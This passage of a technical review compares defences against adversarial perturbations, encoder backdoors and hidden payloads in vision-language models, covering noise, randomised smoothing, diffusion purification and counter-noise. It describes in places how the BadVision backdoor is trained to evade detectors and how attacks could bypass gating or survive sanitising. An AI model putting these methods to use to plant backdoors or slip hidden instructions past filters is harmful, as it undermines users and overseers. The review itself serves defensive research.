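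Xing and colleagues mention an earlier study that found the opposite, with attacked images more sensitive to slight noise. The difference may come from the attacks. An attack that stops as soon as the answer changes leaves the image at the decision boundary, where a small change can restore the original answer. Xing and colleagues used an attack that keeps optimising after the answer has changed, which can move the image much further past the boundary. A defence that works against the first kind of attack may therefore fail against the second.

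### Where the linear picture breaks down

Much stronger noise can restore most of the accuracy lost to an attack. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, tested a version of CLIP on eight sets of images that included pets, flowers, aircraft and satellite pictures. CLIP classified 76.1% of the unmodified images correctly, but an attack with a budget of 4/255 reduced this to 0.01%. Uniform noise of up to 4 levels either way gave no effective protection, while noise of up to 48 levels restored accuracy to 60.5%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.12 of the pixel range, or about 31 levels, restored it to 60.4%.

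No linear model could behave this way, because 60% exceeds the limit of one half. The noise was also much weaker than the linear calculation requires. Uniform noise of up to 48 levels has a standard deviation of about 28, which is seven times the attack's budget. To match the perturbation's effect on a linear score, the standard deviation would have to be about 310 times the budget.

Malik and colleagues propose that the attack moves an image's CLIP vector into a small region where the model gives the wrong answer, surrounded by regions where it behaves normally. Weak noise would leave the vector inside that region, which explains the false stability, while strong noise would move it out. Their measurements support this. As the noise increased, the vectors of attacked images came closer to those of clean images with the same noise. Strong changes of colour and geometry also moved the vectors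 of attacked images further than those of clean ones, so the effect does not depend on a particular kind of noise.

The account also predicts that noise will help less if training has already removed these small regions. Malik and colleagues found this effect in two versions of CLIP trained on perturbed images. Adding noise did not meaningfully improve either model's accuracy under attack. Added noise is therefore unlikely to give much further protection to an encoder already trained this way.

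The combined results imply that strong noise reduced accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to about 65.5%. Malik and colleagues limit this loss by adding the noise only to suspicious images. They first add uniform noise of up to 24 levels to a copy of the image and measure how far the vector moves. If it moves beyond a threshold, they treat the image as attacked and classify it with the stronger noise. Otherwise they classify the original. This raises the average of clean and attacked accuracy from 63.0% to 66.6%, and about 90% of clean images are classified without noise. The researchers chose the threshold on the same eight sets of images, which probably inflates these figures slightly. They also computed the attacks without accounting for the noise, so the results provide little evidence of how well the defence works against an attacker who prepares for it.

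It is uncertain how far these results apply to VLMs that answer in text. CLIP classifies an image using one vector and only has to pick the best match from a list. A model like LLaVA reads hundreds of vectors and may need small details that noise of 30 levels obscures, such as the digits on an invoice. Noise this strong can also make a VLM comply with harmful requests more often. Averaging over many noisy copies of the image can make the answers steadier, but each copy still has to be legible.

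### Before or after resizing

The stage at which a defender adds noise matters as much as the noise's strength. Shrinking a phone photograph twelvefold weakens independent noise by the same factor. To leave 28 levels of noise in the small version, the defender would have to add more than 300 to the original, which is impossible when pixel values run from 0 to 255. The defender should therefore add noise against a perturbation after resizing, directly before the encoder.

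Noise against a hidden message, by contrast, has to go into the file itself, so a system that faces both dangers needs noise in both the file and the encoder. One or two levels in the file destroy a lowest-bit payload, though sturdier schemes require more, and the encoder needs perhaps 30 levels. Customers of a commercial model cannot add noise at the encoder, but they can shrink the image to a size that the service will not reduce further and add that noise before uploading it.

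### Noise against a backdoor trigger

Backdoor triggers need separate tests because the attacker has changed how the encoder responds. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) introduced BadVision, an attack that tampers only with the vision encoder. Its trigger is a single perturbation with a budget of 8/255 that works on any image.

The attacker trains the encoder towards three goals. An image with the trigger should produce nearly the same vectors as a target picture that the attacker chose. An unmodified image should produce its usual vectors. An image with a different perturbation should produce the vectors that the original encoder would give it. This last goal hides the backdoor from detectors that look for encoders unusually sensitive to small perturbations.

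In the CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, BadVision raised the average similarity between triggered images and the target from about 0.29 to 0.85, where 1 means their vectors point in the same direction. LLaVA then mentioned the main subject of the target picture in 100% of its captions for triggered images. For MiniGPT-4, which uses a different encoder, the rate was 98% to 99%. LLaVA's scores on unmodified images fell by only 1.4 points on average.

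In the master's thesis *A noise-based defense for stealthy backdoor attacks in large vision-language models* (University of Massachusetts Dartmouth), Donohue (2026) tested whether small disturbances to the image stop this attack. The disturbances included Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels), low-frequency noise, rotation, scaling, covering part of the image and changes to the colour channels. Pixel-level statistical noise significantly reduced both the similarity to the target and the attack success rate, while geometric and colour-channel changes had little effect. The defence requires no retraining, so a company could use it with an encoder from a source it does not fully trust.

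Donohue concludes that such triggers depend on fragile statistical patterns. A possible reason is that BadVision trains the encoder to respond to one exact perturbation and treat others normally, so the encoder may not respond to the trigger once noise is added. The linear calculation would have predicted that noise fails to disrupt this trigger, since it uses the whole image, but an encoder with such a narrow response is far from linear.

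The weak effect of rotation and scaling is harder to explain. Even a slight rotation changes most pixel values and shifts the pattern relative to the encoder's patches, which should disturb an exact pattern at least as much as noise does. The difference may come from the strength of each disturbance, since a one-degree rotation and heavy Gaussian noise are not comparable. A fair comparison would set each disturbance to a strength that reduces clean performance by the same amount.

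A significant drop in similarity can also leave many attacks working. Liu and Zhang tried a universal perturbation with the same budget on an untampered CLIP encoder. Across five sets of photographs, the average similarity to the target was 0.52 to 0.63, and LLaVA's captions named the target's subject in 10% to 53% of cases. If triggered images in a tampered encoder behave similarly, about half the attacks would still succeed after noise lowered the similarity from 0.85 to 0.63. However, the relation between similarity and ASR is not fixed. An older backdoor that damaged the encoder's normal function had an ASR of at most 4% at a similarity of 0.59. A defender should therefore judge the noise by the ASR and clean performance, and use similarity only to understand why the noise works.

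Noise that works against BadVision may not stop other backdoors. An attacker can train the encoder on noisy triggers, or leave the encoder alone and tamper with the parts of the VLM that developers fine-tune later. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* reports that triggers in models of the second kind act by changing how the model distributes its attention between the image and the text, not through low-level visual patterns. If so, noise that spoils the fine structure of a trigger may have no effect as long as the encoder can still recognise the trigger.

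## Averaging over noisy copies and certified robustness

Noise that defeats BadVision may fail against a different trigger, and experiments cannot rule that out. Randomised smoothing can prove that no change to an image below a certain size alters the answer, whatever method the attacker used. The proof requires hundreds or thousands of noisy copies of each image and covers only small changes. Several defences that need less computation also average over altered copies, but they provide no such proof.

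### From votes to a radius

Cohen and colleagues proposed randomised smoothing for image classifiers in 2019. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, describe the procedure in these steps:

1. Make n copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Run the model on every copy and count how often each answer occurs.
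3. Take the most frequent answer, A.
4. Use the count to calculate a lower bound on p, the probability that a noisy copy produces A.
5. If the bound is above ½, return A together with a certified radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

The certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. The radius limits the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values:

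‖δ‖₂ = √( δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d² )

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the model can answer only A or B. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a share p of them produce A. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud moves with it. The defender knows only p, so the proof has to assume the arrangement of answers that helps the attacker most. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, this is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with A on the near side and B on the far side. For a share p of the original cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original image. The shift brings the image closer to it by ‖δ‖₂, so the share of copies that still produce A is at least

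Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

This share stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than R.

The proof requires no assumptions about the model, so it holds even if someone has tampered with the encoder. It also works when the defender sees only the modified image. If the modification is smaller than the certified radius around that image, the original would have received the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because the proof shows only that the modification didn't change it.

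The defender cannot measure p exactly, so uses the lowest value compatible with the count at a chosen error probability α. If all n copies agree, this value is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001, 100 unanimous copies give p ≥ 93.3% and a radius of 1.50σ. The radius is 2.46σ with 1,000 unanimous copies and 3.20σ with 10,000, so a hundred times as much computation only about doubles it.

### How long a hidden payload is

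An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), noise with σ = 0.25 and agreement of p = 0.99 give a radius of 0.58. To establish that p is at least 0.99, the defender needs the model to give the same answer on all of 688 noisy copies.

A 1,000-bit LSB payload changes about 500 values by 1/255 each, so its length is √500 / 255, or about 0.09. For other embeddings, the length follows from the PSNR:

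‖δ‖₂ = √d · 10^(−PSNR/20)

| Change to a 224 × 224 image | Length | σ needed at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| LSB payload of 1,000 bits | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Payload in every lowest bit | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| Embedding at 40.2 dB | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Embedding at 38.4 dB | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Embedding at 35 dB | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Perturbation using all of an 8/255 budget | 12.2 | 5.2 |

Only the 1,000-bit payload fits within the radius of 0.58. Even this radius requires strong noise, because σ = 0.25 is about 64 pixel levels, roughly twice the strength that lowered CLIP's clean accuracy by about ten percentage points in tests by Malik and colleagues. Covering the embedding at 38.4 dB would require noise with a standard deviation twice the distance from black to white, which would destroy the image. More copies cannot make up for weaker noise, since a radius of 1.08 at σ = 0.25 would require about 800,000 unanimous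 copies.

Inside the radius, the guarantee holds for every embedding scheme, including future ones, because it depends only on the length of the change. A payload outside the radius has no such guarantee but is not necessarily dangerous. The proof covers the worst possible change of a given length, whereas an LSB payload is close to random noise. In the linear model of the previous section, a worst-case change to an image of this size moves the score hundreds of times further than random noise of the same length. A payload in every lowest bit will therefore rarely change an answer, although its length of 1.08 puts it outside the radius.

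The relevant length is that of the change when the defender adds the noise. If LLaVA-1.5 shrinks a phone photograph with a payload in every lowest bit, the remaining change has a length of only about 0.12 before rounding, and noise added after resizing can easily cover it. Models that keep more of the original pixels lose this advantage. At a fixed PSNR, doubling an image's width and height doubles the length of the change. The larger image can also tolerate stronger noise, because its neighbouring pixels are similar, so the two effects may roughly cancel out.

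None of this protects against the decoding route, where a program reads the payload from the original file.

### From labels to written answers

A VLM rarely writes the same sentence twice, so if every wording counted as a separate answer, hardly any answer would win a majority. Seferis and colleagues therefore add a judge, a second language model that sorts the answers into a few classes. It can label each answer as harmful or harmless, match it to one of a robot's permitted commands, or group answers that mean the same thing. To group answers, the judge compares each new one with those already seen and either adds a vote to a match or starts a new group. The VLM and the judge together act as a classifier, so the formula for the radius applies.

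The judge can make mistakes. With two classes and a judge that errs at a rate e, the true share p follows from the share q that the judge reports:

p = ( q − e ) / ( 1 − 2e )

If the judge labels 90% of answers harmless and errs 5% of the time, the true share of harmless answers is 94.4%. Seferis and colleagues conclude that a defender can safely use q, the share the judge labels harmless, without knowing the error rate, as long as that rate is below one half. This is only true if the judge is equally likely to mislabel harmless and harmful answers. Suppose it labels every harmless answer correctly but also labels 30% of the harmful ones harmless. If only 40% of the answers are harmless, it will label 58% harmless. The procedure will then certify a system that mostly gives harmful answers, because the guarantee applies only to the judge's verdict.

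In their experiments, Seferis and colleagues used LLaVA 1.6 as the VLM and Google's Gemma 2 as the judge. They paired an image with requests that the model should refuse, such as instructions for robbing a bank, and calculated how far an attacker could change the image without making most answers harmful. They set σ to 0.5 and α to 0.001 and used up to 10,000 copies.

| Number of copies | Time | Share of the radius from 10,000 copies |
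|---|---|---|
| up to about 50 | 1.6 s | – |
| 100 | 2.8 s | about 50% |
| 1,000 | 38 s | – |

The times are for four Nvidia A100 chips, which process many copies in parallel. A hundred copies also gave about 60% of the radius from 1,000. If the model had refused every copy, the formula would give 47% and 61%, so it probably refused almost every copy for most of the requests. One of the four requests shown individually received no certificate, because the model gave harmful answers to most of the noisy copies.

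Seferis and colleagues describe the average radius as similar to those for image classifiers. It cannot have been above 1.60, the radius obtained at this noise level when all 10,000 noisy copies agree. In a 224 × 224 image, changing every pixel value by one level produces a change of length 1.52, which is just within that limit, but changing every value by two levels exceeds it. Seferis and colleagues present their method as a provable defence against recent attacks, yet many attacks on VLMs use budgets of 8/255 (eight levels) or more.

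The choice of task also makes strong noise look less damaging than it is. Noise with σ = 0.5 (about 127 pixel levels) hides most of a picture. The harmful requests are in the text and need not relate to the image, so the model can refuse them without recognising what the image shows. A certificate of harmlessness would not help a user who asks for an invoice total, because a wrong total would also count as harmless.

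### When the attacker changes the text as well

The certificate for the image holds only if the text stays the same. An attacker who can change both may succeed even if separate certificates cover each change. Suppose an attack on the image alone, or on the text alone, can reduce the share of correct verdicts from 99% to 60%. Most verdicts would still be correct after either attack, but the two together could bring the share below half.

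Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate the worst case for an attack that changes both the image and the text in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the image and replaces some of the text's tokens at random. For every noisy image-text pair, it divides the probability of drawing that pair after the attack by the probability of drawing it before. Because the two kinds of noise are independent, this ratio is the product of a ratio for the image and one for the text. The worst-case classifier gives the original verdict only for pairs whose ratio is below a cut-off, set so that the verdict's share of the votes before the attack matches the observed share. The verdict's share under this classifier after the attack is the guaranteed minimum.

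Delattre and colleagues applied this to LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels combinations of text and image as safe or unsafe. They collected 400 memes whose text and picture were each safe alone but unsafe together. The attacker could add tokens to the end of the text and change the image to make the model label the meme as safe. On the 100 examples for which at least one method gave a useful certificate, the average image radius was 3.76 if the attacker could also add one token, compared with 3.99 for a certificate that covered only the image. The combined certificate covered an average of 3.07 added tokens, compared with 3.26 for a certificate that covered only the text.

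These radii are much larger than those of Seferis and colleagues mainly because the filter does not take a majority vote. It labels a combination unsafe if the share of unsafe verdicts exceeds a threshold τ of 0.0046%. For the image alone, the radius then becomes

R = σ · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ) )

With τ = ½, this is the earlier formula. With τ = 0.0046%, the second term adds 3.91σ to the radius. The reported averages appear to come from σ = 1, so a majority vote would reduce each image-only radius by 3.91, or to zero if it is smaller than that.

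Such a low threshold suits a filter that must not miss anything dangerous, but a single wrong verdict among 10,000 copies of a harmless meme would exceed it. The threshold would also be useless for choosing between answers to an ordinary question, because several answers could pass it at once.

The certificates also cover only small additions to the text. Almost no examples received a certificate if the attacker could add five or more tokens, even when the image was unchanged. An instruction that a program decodes from an image and passes to the model will usually be longer than five tokens. The full calculation took about 500 seconds per example on an Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone.

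Noise modestly reduced the filter's accuracy on the unsafe examples, from 100% to 91.9% with image noise of σ = 1 and to 91.0% when text noise was added. The filter could tolerate this much noise partly because a separate model first removed most of it from each copy. Delattre and colleagues also directly attacked the averaged verdict on 20 examples, but the attack did not break the guarantee.

### Averaging without a guarantee

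Voting over noisy copies can help even if it certifies little robustness. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SmoothVLM, a defence against adversarial patches, which are conspicuous areas an attacker pastes into an image. SmoothVLM makes up to ten copies of the image, blackens a random 5% to 20% of the pixels in each and queries the VLM on each one. A judge decides which answers show the attacker's influence, and the system returns a random answer from the majority. With ten copies, at most 5% of the attacks succeeded.

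If a defence usually works on a single noisy copy, voting over several copies makes it much more reliable. If blackening pixels defeats the patch in 80% of single copies, at least half of ten copies will be free of its influence 99.4% of the time. Sun, Wang and colleagues call this a certified defence, but their guarantee assumes that a patch stops working once a certain share of its pixels is black. Experiments support this assumption for the patches they tested, but an attacker might find one that survives more blackening. Their judge also compared each answer with the attacker's intended output, which a real defender does not know.

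SmoothVLM is poorly suited to hidden modifications because, as its developers acknowledge, it remains vulnerable to small changes spread over the whole image. Blackening a fifth of the pixels leaves four fifths of such a perturbation in place, and in a linear model about four fifths of its effect would remain. The defence also damages the picture. Answers about attacked images matched the original answer's meaning in 67.3% to 95.0% of cases, so with some settings about a third of the answers were wrong or distorted even though the attack had usually failed.

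For a model like CLIP, a defender can average the vectors themselves. Tong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, do this in a method called AOM, short for Anchor-guided One-step linear Movement. As *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains, AOM averages the vectors of several noisy copies to obtain an "anchor" and then moves the image's own vector v in a straight line towards it:

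v′ = (1 − a) · v + a · v_anchor

If a = 1, the anchor replaces the original vector. If a is larger, the vector moves past the anchor, on the assumption that the noise has undone only part of the attack. In tests by Malik and colleagues with ten copies, AOM reduced CLIP's accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to 62.3% at a = 1 and to 53.9% at a = 1.4. At a = 1.4, CLIP with AOM was far more accurate on attacked images (73.7%) than on clean ones.

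Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this odd result in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*. Their own defence averages the vectors of cropped, compressed, blurred or noisy copies of an image, then moves the image's vector towards that average, but 2.5 times as far. One version of CLIP with this defence classified 93.8% of attacked images correctly but only 67.8% of clean ones. The researchers had used the correct labels to compute the attacks, so each perturbation pushed the image away from its true class, and reversing the push revealed that class. When they used CLIP's own predictions instead, accuracy on attacked images was 66.8% on a smaller selection of datasets, slightly below the 67.5% that undefended CLIP achieved on clean images. AOM's 73.7% may be inflated in the same way. A real attacker may not know the correct label, or may aim for a particular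 wrong answer.

The loss of accuracy on clean images depends on both the kind of copies and the length of the move. When Liu and colleagues only averaged the vectors of their varied copies, accuracy was 61.5% on clean images, slightly above the 60.6% without a defence, but just 34.8% on attacked images. The longer move raised accuracy on attacked images to 92.1% and lowered clean accuracy only to 58.9%. With the same move but only noisy copies, clean accuracy fell to 36.1%.

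Malik and colleagues avoid most of this loss in clean accuracy with drift gating, which reserves strong noise for suspicious images. They run AOM only if the drift, the distance that the test noise moves the image's vector, exceeds 0.85. With a = 1.4, gating raised clean accuracy from 53.9% to 72.9% and lowered accuracy on attacked images by only about one point. The remaining loss comes from clean images that the gate wrongly flags as attacked.

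The gate needs only one additional run of the encoder for most clean images, whereas a certificate needs hundreds of runs for every image. But the gate also lets an attacker bypass AOM entirely with a perturbation that changes the answer while keeping the drift below 0.85. The defence-oblivious attacks in these tests did not try to do this. The gate is also unsuitable for encoders trained on perturbed images, because clean and attacked images drift about equally far in those models.

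## Removing the hidden signal: purification, filtering and computed counter-noise

Purification rebuilds the image without the hidden modification and gives the model a single cleaned copy, whereas voting over noisy copies leaves the modification in place and relies on the majority answer to override its effect. The best-known purification method adds strong noise and then removes it with an image-generating model. This restores most of a VLM's performance under attacks that were not designed to get around the defence, and it destroys many payloads, but it also damages small text. Computed counter-noise requires less processing and adds a second perturbation to undo the effect of the first.

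### Adding noise and taking it out again

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which relies on a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. DiffPure first mixes the received image x with Gaussian noise n:

x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

The pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the step t rises from 0 to 1. The defender chooses t. The diffusion model then starts from x_t and removes the noise in many small stages, adding a little fresh noise at each stage.

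Relative to the picture, the noise has a strength of

s = √( (1 − α) / α )

With a common noise schedule, DiffPure adds noise of about 33 pixel levels at t = 0.075 and 66 at t = 0.15. The lower figure is close to the 28 to 31 levels that restored much of CLIP's accuracy in tests by Malik and colleagues, but DiffPure removes the noise before the model processes the image.

Nie and colleagues prove that added noise brings the distribution of attacked images steadily closer to that of clean ones. They also show that, with high probability, the distance between the purified image x̂ and the original x₀ is at most

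‖x̂ − x₀‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + s · C₁ + ½ ln(1/α) · C₂

where δ is the perturbation, C₁ depends mainly on the number of pixel values and C₂ on the diffusion model. The last two terms grow with t, so the limit is lowest when the defender does nothing. The formula therefore describes the cost of purification, and only experiments can show which step is best. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes the same trade-off: too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much removes the content of the picture. On the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection, the best t ranged from 0.075 to 0.15, depending on the type of attack.

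On ImageNet, a standard classifier with DiffPure at t = 0.15 correctly labelled 67.8% of clean images and 40.9% of images under an adaptive attack with a budget of 4/255. The best comparable classifier trained on perturbed images scored 64.0% and 37.9%. *DiffAttack* (2023) later reported stronger attacks designed for this kind of defence.

### Choosing the amount of noise for each image

A fixed step is too strong for some images and too weak for others. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, introduced DiffCAP, which chooses the step separately for each image:

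1. Add a small amount of noise, increasing t by 0.01.
2. Compute the image's vector with a CLIP encoder and compare it with the vector from the previous round.
3. If the cosine similarity of the two vectors is below 0.96, repeat from the first step.
4. Otherwise, stop and remove the noise with the diffusion model.

The researchers found the threshold of 0.96 by adding noise to pairs of clean and attacked images until the similarity scores of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, then averaging the scores of the clean images. Repeating this with 100 to 300 pairs changed the result by only about 0.003.

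Fu and colleagues support DiffCAP with a proof that a classifier recovers its original answer once enough noise is added. The proof uses the same argument as randomised smoothing and likewise requires a lot of noise. For a perturbation that uses the full 4/255 budget in a 224 × 224 image, it would require noise of about 670 pixel levels, even if the classifier answered correctly on 99% of noisy copies of the clean image. DiffCAP adds far less noise, so the proof does not cover this case and the evidence for the defence comes from experiments.

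The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5 on 500 images per task. The table gives scores for clean images and for images attacked with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100, while the other scores are percentages. The attacks were computed without taking the defences into account.

| Defence | Captions, clean / attacked | General questions, clean / attacked | Questions about text in the image, clean / attacked |
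|---|---|---|---|
| none | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.5 / 0.0 | 37.1 / 0.0 |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 / 77.2 | 68.8 / 45.8 | 34.6 / 21.1 |
| CLIPure | 115.1 / 3.4 | 73.3 / 2.1 | 36.1 / 1.4 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 / 105.0 | 67.3 / 66.0 | 20.9 / 22.2 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 / 116.9 | 70.3 / 68.5 | 28.3 / 28.9 |

With either diffusion method, the model performed about as well on attacked images as on clean ones. DiffCAP also stopped attacks that steered MiniGPT-4 towards a chosen caption. The attacks raised the similarity between the model's answers and the target caption from 0.42 to 0.76, and DiffCAP lowered it to 0.44.

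CLIPure fails here because it cleans only the single vector that summarises an image. That is enough for classification, but LLaVA uses the vectors of the individual patches, which CLIPure leaves unchanged. This is a concern for any defence built for CLIP.

DiffCAP outperforms DiffPure partly because DiffPure was run at an unsuitable setting. Against a budget of 2/255, DiffPure's caption score was 11.2 points below DiffCAP's at t = 0.075 but only 5.2 points below at t = 0.02. Against 8/255, it was 18.2 points below at t = 0.02. A defender who knew the attack's strength could therefore get much of DiffCAP's benefit by choosing a fixed t to match.

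DiffCAP does not fully remove the need to guess that strength. For budgets above 4/255, the researchers made it keep adding noise until at least t = 0.04, or about 18 pixel levels. They probably did this because Xing and colleagues found false stability under weak noise, which may make DiffCAP stop before the noise has disrupted the perturbation.

### Lost text and invented detail

The largest losses in the table are in reading text. On clean images, LLaVA lost more than two fifths of its score on questions about text with DiffPure, almost a quarter with DiffCAP and only 7% with JPEG-DL, a trainable version of JPEG compression. Under the weaker attack of 2/255, LLaVA scored higher on these questions with JPEG-DL (27.2%) than with DiffPure (22.0%). This kind of filter takes about 0.01 seconds per image and may suit a company that mostly processes documents and expects weak perturbations, but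 it fails against strong ones. At 16/255, LLaVA's caption score was 5.0 with JPEG-DL, 100.0 with DiffPure and 109.7 with DiffCAP.

Purification can change an image's pixels more than the attack did. In the caption test at 4/255, purified images had a PSNR relative to the originals of 25.4 dB with DiffPure and 29.8 dB with DiffCAP, compared with about 30 dB for a full 8/255 perturbation. These changes do less harm because they are not chosen to mislead the model.

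Some of these changes may still introduce errors that matter. If the noise hides a faint digit on an invoice, the diffusion model fills the gap with whatever its training makes plausible, which may be a sharp but incorrect digit that is harder to notice than a blurred one. Fu and colleagues tested a related danger by asking a larger LLaVA model whether particular objects were present in clean images. DiffCAP raised the scores slightly, from 82.7–85.0 to 83.2–86.3, so it did not make the model report more absent objects overall. However, the test does not separate small objects from large ones or cover text.

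The diffusion model's training also limits what it can rebuild. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, argue that a model trained on natural scenes distorts other material, such as faces, charts and documents. They did not measure this, but the losses on text are consistent with it. They also point out that these models produce images of a fixed size, while newer VLMs accept many sizes. Shrinking a large document for purification would discard detail the VLM could have used.

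### Destroying a payload without knowing the scheme

Steganographic sanitising aims to make any hidden payload unreadable while keeping the picture intact. *SUDS* (Robinette, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained to compress and rebuild pictures. The first network reduces a picture to 128 pairs of values, each an average and a spread. The program draws one random number from each pair, and the second network rebuilds the picture from these 128 numbers. Training uses only clean images and rewards accurate reconstruction, so the numbers should describe the visible content and leave no room for the payload.

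The researchers hid one picture inside another with three schemes. The LSB scheme overwrote the four lowest bits. Dependent deep hiding (DDH) used a neural network that adapts the payload to the cover image, while universal deep hiding (UDH) produced a pattern that can be added to any cover. On small greyscale images of handwritten digits, SUDS made all three kinds of payload unrecognisable. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 5 pixel levels did so only for UDH. Its failure on LSB is unsurprising, because the highest of the four overwritten bits changes a pixel value by 8 levels and often survives such weak noise.

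SUDS also blocked a backdoor. The researchers trained a digit classifier on data in which 40% of the images contained a hidden digit and were labelled as that digit. The classifier named the hidden digit in 93.3% of manipulated test images, but in only 0.6% after SUDS rebuilt them. Its accuracy on clean images fell only from 98.0% to 97.2%. The trigger was an entire hidden picture, which a compressed description of the visible digit easily omits, but a trigger that looks like normal image content could survive.

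The compression that removes payloads also removes detail. A few dozen numbers can describe a handwritten digit well, but not a photograph. In *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models*, Robinette, Moyer and Johnson (2023) found that SUDS still destroyed payloads in 32 × 32-pixel colour photographs but damaged the photographs too much to meet their standard. Their replacement, DM-SUDS, adds noise and then removes it with a publicly available diffusion model, much like DiffPure. It needs no examples of steganography.

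They measured success by correlation, where 1 means that two pictures match. The sanitised picture had to correlate with the cover at 0.95 or higher, and the recovered payload with the original payload at 0.30 or lower. The first three rows below are averages over 1,000 pairs of small photographs, and the last two use 500 images per scheme, each 128 × 128 pixels.

| Scheme | Gaussian noise, picture / payload | SUDS, picture / payload | DM-SUDS, picture / payload |
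|---|---|---|---|
| LSB | 0.92 / 0.02 | 0.93 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.01 |
| DDH | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.92 / 0.24 | 0.95 / 0.25 |
| UDH | 0.92 / 0.39 | 0.94 / 0.04 | 0.97 / 0.04 |
| DDH, larger images | – | – | 0.98 / 0.04 |
| PRIS, larger images | – | – | 0.96 / 0.30 |

Only DM-SUDS met both conditions for all three schemes. The image errors imply that the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of about 20 levels, enough to destroy the LSB payload but not the payloads hidden by the learned schemes. The Gaussian noise also remained visible in the images, whereas DM-SUDS removed most of the noise it added.

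PRIS, a learned scheme designed to survive JPEG compression, only just met the standard. Its average payload correlation equals the limit of 0.30, so many individual payloads were probably above it. The limit is also generous if the payload is text. If the recovery errors behaved like independent Gaussian noise, each pixel value could still carry

−½ log₂( 1 − 0.30² ) ≈ 0.07 bits

or about 3,300 bits over the 49,152 values of the image. That is enough for some 400 characters with an ideal error-correcting code. The true capacity is probably much lower, because errors in neighbouring pixels are related, but a hidden picture that no longer looks like the original does not prove that a short instruction could not get through. At a correlation of 0.04, the same calculation leaves only about 57 bits.

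Robinette, Moyer and Johnson also varied the amount of noise in DM-SUDS. At 25 of 1,000 steps, a hidden boat was still visible in the recovered payload. At 1,000 steps, the payload was gone, but the picture was blurred. Fewer than half of the settings they tried both removed the payload and preserved the picture for all the schemes. When they ran the diffusion model without adding noise first, payloads survived at many settings, including the highest. The denoiser evidently treats part of a payload as normal image content unless noise has already covered it.

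These tests used small images and no VLM. DM-SUDS took about 0.1 seconds for a 32 × 32 pixel image and 1.6 to 2.2 seconds for a 128 × 128 one. A phone photograph has about 740 times as many pixels as the larger image, so a defender would have to shrink it first, split it into tiles or accept a long wait.

### Pushing the image away from the attack

Counter-noise replaces random noise with changes computed for the particular image. Xing and colleagues call their version test-time counterattacks (TTC). It looks for a small change c that moves the image's CLIP vector as far as possible from its present position:

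maximise ‖E(x + c) − E(x)‖ subject to |c| ≤ 4/255 for every pixel value

where E is the vision encoder. This is an adversarial attack without a target or a correct label. It can help if the first attack has trapped the vector in a small region of wrong answers, as Malik and colleagues propose. Almost any sufficiently large move then leads out, and the visible content of the picture tends to bring the vector back to a normal position. The method does not know where the original vector was.

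Such a push would not help a clean image, so TTC first adds random noise of up to 4 levels and measures how far the vector moves. If it moves by more than a fifth of its length, TTC treats the image as clean and adds nothing further. If it moves less, TTC treats the stability as false and computes the counter-noise in a few steps. The drift gate of Malik and colleagues uses the opposite rule because its test noise is much stronger.

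Across 16 sets of images, an attack with a budget of 1/255 reduced CLIP's accuracy to 2.7%. Random noise of up to 4 levels raised accuracy to 3.9% and TTC raised it to 39.2%, so the computed direction accounts for nearly all of the gain. TTC lowered accuracy on clean images from 61.5% to 59.8% on average, but from 59.7% to 49.4% on ImageNet. Against a budget of 4/255, it needed five steps instead of two and reached only 20.6%. Too many steps damage weakly perturbed images, so the defender again has to guess the strength of the attack.

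*FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same objective but sets the noise strength for each image. Its test for attacked images combines the two kinds of drift by subtracting the movement under noise of up to 4 levels from the movement under noise of up to 32 levels. A large difference indicates an attack. Finally, the method averages over flipped and cropped versions of the image.

With FPT-Noise, CLIP correctly classified 55.1% of images under the same kind of attack at 1/255, and 60.4% of clean images. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, accuracy was 56.9% with FPT-Noise and 6.9% with TTC. Most of this gap seems to come from TTC's test for attacked images. When Deng and colleagues put that test into FPT-Noise, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 10.4%. TTC probably mistook most of the AutoAttack images for clean ones and so never computed counter-noise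 for them.

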